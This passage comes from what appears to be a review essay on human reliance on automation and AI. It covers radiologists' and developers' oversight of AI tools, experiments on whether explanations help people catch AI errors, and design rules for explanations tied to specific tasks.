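The rejection rate alone does not show whether radiologists are learning or deferring to the system. Suppose that 80 of every 100 flags are right. In the first year, radiologists reject all 20 wrong flags and 10 right ones, making 10 mistakes. In the second year, they reject only 12 flags. If all 12 are wrong, the radiologists make eight mistakes by accepting the other eight wrong flags. If a third of the rejected flags are right, as in the first year, they reject four right flags and accept 12 wrong ones, making 16 mistakes. In both cases, the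 recorded rejection rate falls from 30% to 12%.

It is also unclear whether individual radiologists changed. The average radiologist appears in the data for only 1.7 years, so many of those using the tool at the end were not there at the start. Years since medical school made no clear difference to how often radiologists accepted flags.

Radiologists seemed to differ a great deal, with some rejecting half of the flags and others almost none, even after five years. Part of this difference is probably chance, because many of them saw few flags. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, and the tool flagged about 11% of scans, which makes about seven flags a year. If every radiologist had the same 12% chance of rejecting each flag, about 41% of those with seven flags would reject none in a given year. A radiologist who had only two flags and rejected one would appear to reject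 half.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the image that had triggered an alert. Radiologists who did this for 8% of alerts accepted 81% of flags, as did those who did it for 45%. Those who did it for about a quarter of alerts accepted 91%. The radiologists who seldom checked the image may have rejected flags without looking, and those who checked most often may have rejected them after careful inspection, so the same rate of reliance can result from different habits.

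Follow-up scans don't show whether the radiologists or the tool was right. Only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the tool did not flag, neither the radiologists nor the tool found a clot in 54% of the follow-up scans, either because the first diagnosis was wrong or because the treatment had worked.

### Developers who supervise AI agents

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands on a developer's computer. The developer mostly supervises small actions, and the software can log every approval, interruption and complaint.

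Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its requests for permission to act. Anthropic published the figure to justify replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, and suggests that many users approve by reflex. The figure alone doesn't show this, because careful users could also have approved 97% of the requests if that share of the actions was safe and useful.

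Other figures show more directly that many users do not check each action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Yet users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

This looks like mixed reliance on a single machine. The pattern also fits Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In those sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. However, the approval figures combine all users. Those who ask for plans may be more careful than those who approve every command, and someone may reject a plan because they have changed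 their mind about what they want.

An independent dataset shows how developers respond once they have seen what the agent did. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects, collected over eight months. Developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns (a turn is one request and the work that follows it). In another 45.7%, they pushed back afterwards by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They kept 59% of the code it wrote. A language model classified the pushback, and the developers had volunteered to publish their logs, so the percentages may not apply to developers in general. Even so, they make it unlikely that developers who approve commands without checking also accept the results without checking.

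Pushback only works for problems that developers notice. In 41% of sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that went into the project, a practice called "vibe coding". An automatic scanner found about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line in this code as in code that people had written themselves. Developers still kept more of the agent's code in these sessions (65%) than when they shared the writing (56%). Baumann and colleagues note that the code might have suited developers better, or developers might have examined it less. Vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to more than half in recent months, so it matters which explanation is right.

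Developers supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to 9%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

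That would be more selective reliance, but the figures allow other explanations. An agent that works without approvals may do more in each turn. If it takes twice as many actions per turn, interrupting 9% of turns means fewer interruptions per action than interrupting 5% did before. Users who disliked the agent also probably gave up long before their 750th session. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026), a reprint of the original text, describes trust building steadily but notes that some users may just be changing the default settings to fit their preferences.

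Knowledge of the task may matter more than practice with the tool. In the larger Anthropic study, experts at the task delegated more than novices: a typical request from an expert led to 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. When sessions ran into trouble, experts still reached verified success, such as passing tests, in 15% of them, and novices in 4%. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, while everyone else abandoned 5–7%. But a model judged each person's expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether they corrected the agent, so the study did not measure expertise and supervision independently.

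### Where reliance was selective

| Workers | How they used the machine | What they could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's officers | Followed wrong positions for more than 30 hours | Loran-C, radar, lookouts |
| Air traffic controllers | Often acted before the alert | The traffic on their screens |
| Child-welfare screeners | Investigated about 71% of cases that deserved the mandatory label and 57% of those that had it by mistake | The call and public records |
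| Lung radiologists | Investigated disagreements and often changed their minds | Detailed scans they could adjust |
| Breast and bone-age radiologists | Mostly ignored the tool | Little time, or a single X-ray |
| Radiologists looking for clots | Rejected nearly 30% of flags at first, later about 12% | The full scan |
| Software developers | Approved 97% of actions but rejected 39% of plans | The plan, the code and whether it worked |

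Blanket refusal was most common where checking the machine was difficult or took time that people did not have. The breast and bone-age radiologists came closest to blanket refusal, while the crew of the *Royal Majesty* and developers responding to permission requests came closest to blanket acceptance. Screeners and lung radiologists were more selective, and both had other evidence they could use to question a result.

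Other evidence is not enough on its own. The ship's officers had plenty but no reason to consult it, because the GPS normally worked and its display gave little sign that anything had changed. The tool's results differed from the lung radiologists' own judgments in most cases, so the radiologists had frequent practice in deciding which was right. Pilots are more like the ship's officers in this respect, since they seldom experience a serious surprise.

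The same people can over-rely and under-rely. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* seems to have done both at once. As a group, the screeners followed many wrong labels and overrode many correct ones. It is less certain how often one person does both, because most of these researchers reported averages for whole workplaces. Averages can also make workers look selective when none of them are. If half the radiologists in a hospital accepted every flag and the other half rejected every flag, the hospital would accept 50% of flags.

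Experience did not reliably make people more selective in trusting machines. Long service at sea and years since medical school made no clear difference. Practice with a particular tool changed how radiologists and developers relied on it, but the evidence does not show that they became better at spotting its mistakes. Anyone who defends the Patriot crews on the grounds that they lacked the experience to trust the system selectively therefore needs to specify what kind of experience would have helped. Seeing the machine's errors soon after relying on it is more likely to have helped than years in the job.

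### What field studies cannot show

Accident reports make over-reliance look more common than it is. Suppose that half of the officers in a shipping fleet always check the GPS against another instrument, and the other half never do. The GPS fails on ten voyages, five under each kind of officer. The careful officers notice the failure, and the other five ships run aground. Investigators will find over-reliance in every accident, even though only half of the fleet's officers over-rely on the GPS. They will also learn nothing from the voyages on which careless officers had a working GPS.

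Under-reliance is harder to find than over-reliance because it seldom causes an event that anyone investigates. If a radiologist dismisses a cancer that software correctly marked on a breast scan, it may go undiagnosed for years, and it may then be impossible to say whether earlier treatment would have helped.

Logs avoid the bias towards accidents, but they record people's actions without their reasons, and none of these researchers asked people to rate their trust in each function. The studies are therefore much better evidence that reliance varies between tasks than that trust does.

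Hospitals could use later biopsy results to sort an AI tool's flags into right and wrong ones, then calculate how often radiologists had followed each kind. This would only partly solve the problem of not knowing when the tool was right, because doctors mostly order biopsies for patients whose scans already worried someone. A cancer that both the radiologist and the tool missed might never enter the calculation.

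## Whether explanations help people judge when to rely on AI

If experimenters know in advance which of an AI system's answers are wrong, they can test whether an explanation helps people reject those answers while still accepting the right ones.

In their 2018 preprint, Hoffman and colleagues hypothesized that good, satisfying explanations give users a good mental model of the AI, and that users with a good mental model trust the AI appropriately and perform well with it.

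Any step in this chain could fail. Users may like an explanation but learn nothing from it. Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking users whether an explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the system, but those who agree may be wrong. Users may also understand the AI well but be unable to tell whether its latest answer is right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) distinguishes explanations that help people predict what a model will do from those that help them judge whether a given answer is correct.

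Some explanations highlight the words or parts of an image that most influenced the answer, some argue for the answer in ordinary sentences, and others set out reasoning step by step. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Such an explanation would give users a false mental model, though it might still help them check the answer.

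### Switching and holding firm

Suppose the customs officer classifies each parcel alone, then sees the aid's answer and can change their mind. Two measures describe how well the officer uses the advice:

Relative AI reliance = cases where the officer was wrong, the aid was right and the officer switched ÷ all cases where the officer was wrong and the aid was right

Relative self-reliance = cases where the officer was right, the aid was wrong and the officer held firm ÷ all cases where the officer was right and the aid was wrong

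*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas and credits them to Schemmer and colleagues (2023).

Out of 200 parcels, suppose the officer and the aid are both right about 120 and both wrong about 10. Only the aid is right about 40, and only the officer is right about 30. If the officer never changes an answer when the two agree, and never finds the right answer when both are wrong, the results might look like this:

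| What the officer does | Switches when only the aid is right | Holds firm when only the officer is right | Parcels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 0% | 100% | 150 |
| Always follows the aid | 100% | 0% | 160 |
| Sees the aid's answers and decides | 70% | 60% | 166 |
| Also sees persuasive explanations | 90% | 30% | 165 |
| Also sees explanations that expose errors | 80% | 80% | 176 |

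The persuasive explanations make the officer follow the aid more often, whether or not it is right, and accuracy hardly changes. To help the officer judge when to rely on the aid, an explanation has to raise either the percentage of correct advice the officer follows or the percentage of wrong advice the officer rejects, without lowering the other much.

Accuracy alone can hide this difference. If the aid were much better than the officer, parcels that only the aid judged correctly would far outnumber those that only the officer did. Anything that made the officer follow the aid more often, even a meaningless explanation, would then improve overall accuracy.

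The measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI are both wrong. They also require people to answer once before seeing the AI's advice, which may change how they treat it. Many experimenters skip the first answer and just count how often people accept right and wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, notes that there is little research on whether they are valid across fields.

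Both measures also grade each decision by its outcome, so they count a person as over-relying when the machine turns out to be wrong, even if following it was a sensible policy. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) therefore separates this "outcome-graded" reliance from "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether following the machine was a good policy.

### Explanations that made people agree more

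Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that in all the earlier studies where explanations had made people more accurate, the AI alone was more accurate than the people it was helping. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so relying on it entirely would have been more accurate.

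Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for reviews and a short written argument for LSAT questions.

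In the beer review task, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was also better than the AI alone. When they also saw an explanation of the answer, they were right 88% of the time. In all three tasks, none of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing confidence. Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

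The comparison was with a confidence score, which already gives people some idea of when to doubt the AI. Explanations might still help someone who has only the AI's answer.

Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI misjudged a review, explaining its answer made people about 5% more accurate than showing only its confidence. Most people working alone got these reviews right, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the AI make obvious mistakes learned to rely on it less.

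Some types of explanation can also make people more likely to accept correct AI advice but less likely to resist wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people switched correctly to the AI's answer more often when explanations included examples than when they showed only which features mattered. But people who saw examples resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. Both effects were statistically significant, though their size was very uncertain.

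### Making people think first

People may accept wrong advice because they don't read the explanation carefully. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which are ways of making people think harder. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

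Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. On the meals the AI got wrong, people picked out the right ingredient as follows:

| Help from the AI | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
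| Suggestion and explanation with a forcing function | 27% | 57% |

The forcing functions prevented some over-reliance, but people still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than they would have without the AI. Overall accuracy didn't improve significantly either. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. People seem to have become more reluctant to follow the AI in general, as well as slightly better at spotting its mistakes.

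The AI's suggestions alone might have caused the full drop from 49% to 8%. In the reported groups, everyone who had help from the AI could also see an explanation, so we can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the suggestions.

Participants who trusted the AI more were worse at judging when to rely on it. They followed more of its wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove, but not more of its right ones. People least liked the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

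### When checking is cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that whether people accept wrong advice depends on how they weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If reading the explanation is as much work as doing the task, it won't make checking more attractive.

In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

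Highlighted paths reduced over-reliance in large mazes, which take a long time to solve alone, but not in small or medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation, because people had to trace them through the maze. When the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Offering 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced over-reliance.

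A simple rule describes the choice. Let p be the chance, in the person's opinion, that the AI is wrong, r the chance that checking would reveal an error, L the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when:

prL > c

Suppose accepting a wrong exit is as bad as losing five minutes, the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and checking always reveals an error. A check is then worth making if it takes up to one minute. Someone who needs three minutes to solve the maze should accept the AI's answer, but someone who can trace a highlighted path in 20 seconds should check it.

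The rule also shows how the same explanation can have opposite effects. If the highlighted path looks so professional that the person thinks the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, checking is worth at most 15 seconds to them. They then no longer think checking is worth doing, even though the explanation has made it much faster.

Fok similarly concludes from a review of earlier experiments that explanations are useful only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer. Most tasks do not allow easy verification with any kind of explanation. A maze is an exception, because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. Highlighting a word in a beer review does not provide that kind of proof, because the reader still has to decide what the reviewer meant.

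Unlike the 2018 hypothesis, this account does not need trust as an intermediate step. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep differences in trust from affecting their results, for example by not telling people during the main task whether their answers were right. Explanations still reduced over-reliance in large mazes. An explanation can therefore improve performance by making one answer easier to check, even if the user's general opinion of the AI stays the same.

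### Clinicians and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients in American hospitals. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with a reasonably accurate model and some with a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

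About half the clinicians also saw heat maps, which mark the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a model's prediction. The researchers compared accuracy with the 73.0% that clinicians achieved without AI:

| AI model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. The 95% confidence interval for their effect ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

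The result is surprising because some of the errors look easy to spot. One model gave patients aged 80 or over a high chance of pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

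One possible explanation is the effort required to check a prediction. A heat map might show that the model predicted pneumonia from an 80-year-old patient's bones, which is a bad reason, but the patient could still have pneumonia. The clinician still had to make the diagnosis to find out whether the prediction was wrong, so the heat map made it easier to detect a flaw in the model but hardly any easier to detect a wrong answer.

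### What the experiments up to 2023 add up to

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

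It mattered more who was better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, and when the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which researchers used the same design for three tasks, including these two:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
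| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. This fits the idea that judging when to rely on AI depends on detecting its errors. Someone who knows birds can check a suggested species at a glance, but people who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews have little to check the AI against, even with an explanation.

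### Language models' explanations and sources

Most of these experiments used AI classifiers that need a separate method to produce an explanation. Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional language model called Theta answered half of them correctly. The researchers varied whether its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

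The first two columns show the share of questions people got right, and the last is their average.

| What came with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Much as Bansal and colleagues found, the explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what an aid to judgement should do.

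The best choice depends on how often the model is wrong. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had responded in the same way, they would have got about 72% right with explanations, 69% with sources and 74% with both. But people who accepted every answer would have got 90%. The researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so their participants had little knowledge they could use to overrule the model.

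Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% of the time for those who had sources but did not click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the sources that language models provide.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of them included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but Theta's population figures were about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. A reader can catch this kind of error with simple arithmetic. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. Because only three explanations were contradictory, the difference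 may partly reflect the questions they accompanied.

Explanations can also discourage people from looking at better evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants could inspect the evidence behind an AI system's verdicts. They did so in every version of the experiment, but less often when the system explained itself in ordinary language. When an explanation seemed inadequate or flawed, they went back to the evidence. This is sensible if people can recognise bad explanations, but a convincing explanation for a wrong verdict would stop them from checking when they most need to.

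Seeing an AI's reasoning may also lead people to use less of their own knowledge. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) states this conclusion in its title. The longer of the study's two versions of the AI's reasoning was a language model's summary of the original, reduced to three reasons that supported the decision. Participants therefore read a case for the AI's answer without any doubts or dead ends that the full reasoning might have contained.

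### Whether people notice flawed reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which could make errors much easier to detect if people read it critically. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with 800 people, each of whom read one model's moral judgement of a situation shown in a picture and a short text. The researchers inserted an error into some of the chains of reasoning. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error and how far they would trust the system to make similar judgements, rated from 1 to 7.

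| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People noticed contradictions and invented details fairly often but usually missed gaps in the argument. Gaps are harder to notice because readers have to work out for themselves what the missing step should have been. They were also the most common flaw that Park and colleagues found in unaltered model reasoning.

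Confident wording made people less likely to report errors but didn't significantly change their trust or agreement. Park and colleagues conclude that people mostly trust a model when they agree with its verdict, whatever the quality of its reasoning. This conclusion is somewhat too pessimistic, since average trust fell by about a point when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail. But the participants had just answered a question about errors, which probably made them more critical than someone reading a chatbot's reasoning at home.

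### Results that reverse the earlier picture

The clearest recent success involves LSAT questions, one of the tasks that Bansal and colleagues had used. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compares four kinds of support:

| Support | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
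| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations improved both kinds of decision, so they did more than persuade people to agree with the AI. The figures imply that the AI answered about 60% of the questions correctly. Someone who always followed it would therefore have done better than the average participant in the other three groups, but worse than those who saw the language model's explanations.

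One possible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the passage and may notice where the argument goes wrong. But readers could check the experts' explanations in the same way, and those helped much less, so the quality or detail of the explanation must matter too. Even with the best support, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

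Explanations do not always help people judge when to rely on AI. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied advice from AI that combines different types of input. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined piece of advice, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of input. But people were no better at telling right advice from wrong. When the AI was wrong, they overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The small improvement seems to have come from people following the AI more often in general.

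The newest pooled results are more favourable to explanations than those from 2024. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The gain from working with AI rather than alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

This could mean that language models write more useful explanations than older systems did. It could also mean that people followed a better AI more readily, because a comparison with people working alone does not show whether they judged the AI's advice well or simply followed it. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI still did worse on average than the better of people alone and the AI alone. The analysis also compares different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways. The LSAT result is better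 evidence that explanations can improve judgement, because it separates cases where the AI's advice was right from cases where it was wrong.

### Novices on artificial tasks

Most participants in these experiments were online workers who spent about 15 minutes on a task they would never do again. The researchers chose mazes, meals and beer reviews because people can judge them without training. Experts who care about the outcome might get much more from an explanation, since they can recognize a good reason. The 2026 analysis gives this idea some support, because online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did.

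Experiments with professionals have not been much more encouraging. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the biased models misled clinicians even when heat maps showed what was wrong. The literature review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The increase from 87.7% to 88.5% was not statistically significant.

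Both studies used heat maps, which are among the least informative explanations. The studies are good evidence that heat maps do not help even experts, but they do not show how a radiologist would respond to a written argument about particular features of a scan. The lung radiologists in the previous section used their AI tool well without any explanation, because they could examine the spot it had circled.

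In other respects, the artificial tasks probably make people look better at catching errors than they would be at work. The AI was wrong on 20% of the mazes, 25% of the meals and half of Kim and colleagues' questions. If the maze AI were wrong only 1% of the time, it would be worth spending three seconds on a check instead of a minute, and even a highlighted path would take too long to trace. A person could then reasonably stop checking, but would miss every error.

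Short experiments also only partly test the 2018 hypothesis, which concerns a mental model that users refine with experience. Most of these researchers asked whether an explanation helped users spot an error in the current case. They seldom asked whether users learned which kinds of task the AI does badly, which users must know to develop justified mixed trust. After reading 50 explanations, a customs officer might realise that the aid judges parcels largely by their shape, and so doubt its answer on the antique sextant before seeing it. To test for this learning, researchers could remove the explanations after a few weeks, introduce new kinds of parcel and see whether the officer still knew when to overrule the aid.

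## How to design explanations for users with mixed trust

If people's trust should differ between tasks, explanations should help them tell those tasks apart. Five design rules follow:

1. Explain where the machine fails as well as why it gave this answer.
2. Let users try difficult and borderline cases.
3. Answer practical questions, such as what to do when the machine is wrong.
4. Show what the machine is doing and what it will do next.
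5. Let users redirect the machine, one function at a time if possible.

Researchers have tested giving users explanations of where an AI fails. The other rules are based more on argument and on past failures in cockpits and missile batteries.

### What users need to find out

In their 2018 preprint, Hoffman and colleagues list six things users do when exploring how far to trust an AI. Only one is checking the reasons for accepting its output. Most of the others are about when to be careful. For example, users should learn to anticipate when a recommendation will look trustworthy but not be, and find warning signs they can use under time pressure. They should also learn when not to trust a machine, "perhaps especially if it is working as it should".

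A machine working normally outside its competence envelope often gives no sign of trouble. Suppose an AI tool reviews changes to a company's software one file at a time. A programmer deletes a permission check from one file, wrongly believing that another file contains the same check. The tool finds nothing wrong with either file and passes the change. It could explain truthfully that neither file contains an unsafe command, but that explanation would not help the reviewer catch the mistake.

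The preprint also lists ten questions that make users want an explanation. Heat maps address "What did it just do?", but users also ask "What do I do if it gets it wrong?" and "How do I avoid the failure modes?" *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, 2023) extends the list to 14. One of the new questions is what to do "if I mistrust or distrust the tool". For a user with mixed trust, the best answer is probably a procedure, such as asking a colleague who knows the permission system.

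They also recommend showing users cases that fall just inside or just outside a category. Our reviewer could put both pieces of code into one file and run the tool again. If it now reports the missing check, the reviewer has learned something about every change that affects several files. If the tool is a language model, the reviewer should run both versions several times because its answers can vary. Examples of failure help only users who already know what normal performance looks like. Other users may become frustrated and distrustful.

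### Teaching people where an AI fails

The simplest approach is to tell users which kinds of item the AI handles badly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 online workers, who spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Each person judged 30 items. Some worked alone, some saw a simulated AI's answers, and some saw those answers plus notes on ten items of a kind that the AI handled badly. A typical note gave the model's accuracy for that type of item as 20%. The AI was correct on three of these ten items and on 19 of the other 20.

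On reviews and birds, people who saw the notes were significantly more accurate than people working alone. They were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw the AI's answers without notes, which is the comparison relevant to the design rule. The notes helped most clearly with two similar kinds of woodpecker. The AI's answers made people worse at telling them apart, and the notes prevented this.

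In the fake-review task, the notes did not help participants judge the reviews they were attached to. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI. A review is either genuine or fake, so when the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on reviews without notes and reversed its answer on reviews with notes would have got 26 of the 30 right, or 87%. The AI alone got 73%, and participants did worse even with the notes. A note should therefore include what to do about the failure rate as well as the rate itself.

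Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used an algorithm to choose which failures to teach. It searches for groups of similar cases in which people should rely on the AI more or less than they do. For each group, it calculates:

Gain = users' errors now − users' errors if they followed the rule for this group

Explaining a failure that users already notice brings little or no gain, however often the failure happens. Because users have limited attention, the gain from an explanation is a better basis for choosing what to explain than the AI's error rate.

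A language model then describes each group in words, and a tutorial teaches the groups one at a time. In the main test, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs. They first saw a card with the AI's overall accuracy (78%, against 72% for people) and its accuracy on particular kinds of image, such as 62% on those with one to four traffic lights. In each lesson, they judged an image and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then read a description of the image's group and looked at more examples. They repeated any lessons they got wrong.

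The tutorial raised accuracy by about 5% compared with no tutorial. It had no effect in a second test, which used multiple-choice exam questions and answers from GPT-3.5. Recommendations about when to rely on the AI made people less accurate when shown without the tutorial. One possible reason is that people who learn to doubt an answer about law or chemistry still have to know the right one.

In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, participants had to describe the AI's weak areas for themselves. Only half did so accurately, which suggests that many users will not work out an AI's failures from examples alone. Those who described the weak areas accurately performed better, though this may be because they were more attentive.

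### Seeing and changing what the machine does next

Explaining a past answer does little to help users of a machine that acts by itself. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that designers should make such machines observable and directable from the start. Users should be able to see what the machine is doing and what it will do next, and to redirect it easily when they see a need to intervene.

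The pilot studies give good reason to design for observability, since weak feedback was one of the conditions that made surprises likely. Showing users the system's next action gives them some of the missing feedback while they still have time to act. For instance, an AI coding agent could list the files it is about to change.

Directability is especially useful to people with mixed trust. Suppose a developer trusts an agent to write tests but not to alter the customer database. If the only control is an off switch, the developer has to either allow both or stop using the agent. With separate controls, they can leave the tests to the agent and do the database work themselves. The Army made a similar change to Patriot when it separated automatic tracking from permission to fire.

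Nash (2024) examined 189 software incidents involving automation and found that people had to intervene to resolve 75% of them. The share for all faults is probably lower, because faults that automation fixes without human help may never become incidents. Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that the need for collaborative skills grows as machines become more intelligent. This is plausible for coding agents, because an early mistake in a long series of actions can affect everything that follows.

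### Two explanations from a code review tool

Suppose the code review tool has passed 1,000 changes. Of these, 900 are ordinary and contain five flaws that the tool missed. The other 100 alter permission checks across several files and contain 15 such flaws. A human reviewer has time to read 100 changes and finds 80% of the flaws in them.

| | General confidence statement | Explanation tied to the task |
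|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | "98% of the changes this tool passes are safe." | "This tool checks one file at a time. When it passes a permission change that affects several files, 15% contain a flaw. Check that the export page still asks for permission, or run a joint review of both files." |
| Changes the reviewer reads | 100 at random | The 100 permission changes |
| Flaws in those changes | 2 on average | 15 |
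| Flaws the reviewer finds | 1.6 on average | 12 |

Both statements are true, and the general one is perfectly calibrated. But the explanation tied to the task lets the reviewer find more than seven times as many flaws with the same amount of reading.

A confidence score for each change might work just as well for choosing what to read, if it were lower for permission changes. However, it would not show the reviewer what to look for or provide a way to check both files together.

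### Measuring trust by task and over time

The company could test the explanation by asking reviewers to estimate how many of every 100 changes passed by the tool are safe. It could ask this separately for ordinary changes and permission changes, then compare the answers with the tool's record.

Hoffman and colleagues recommend repeating trust questions after individual trials or explanations, partway through an experiment, and at the end. Repeated answers would show whether one conspicuous error affects a reviewer's trust in everything the tool does or only in one kind of change.

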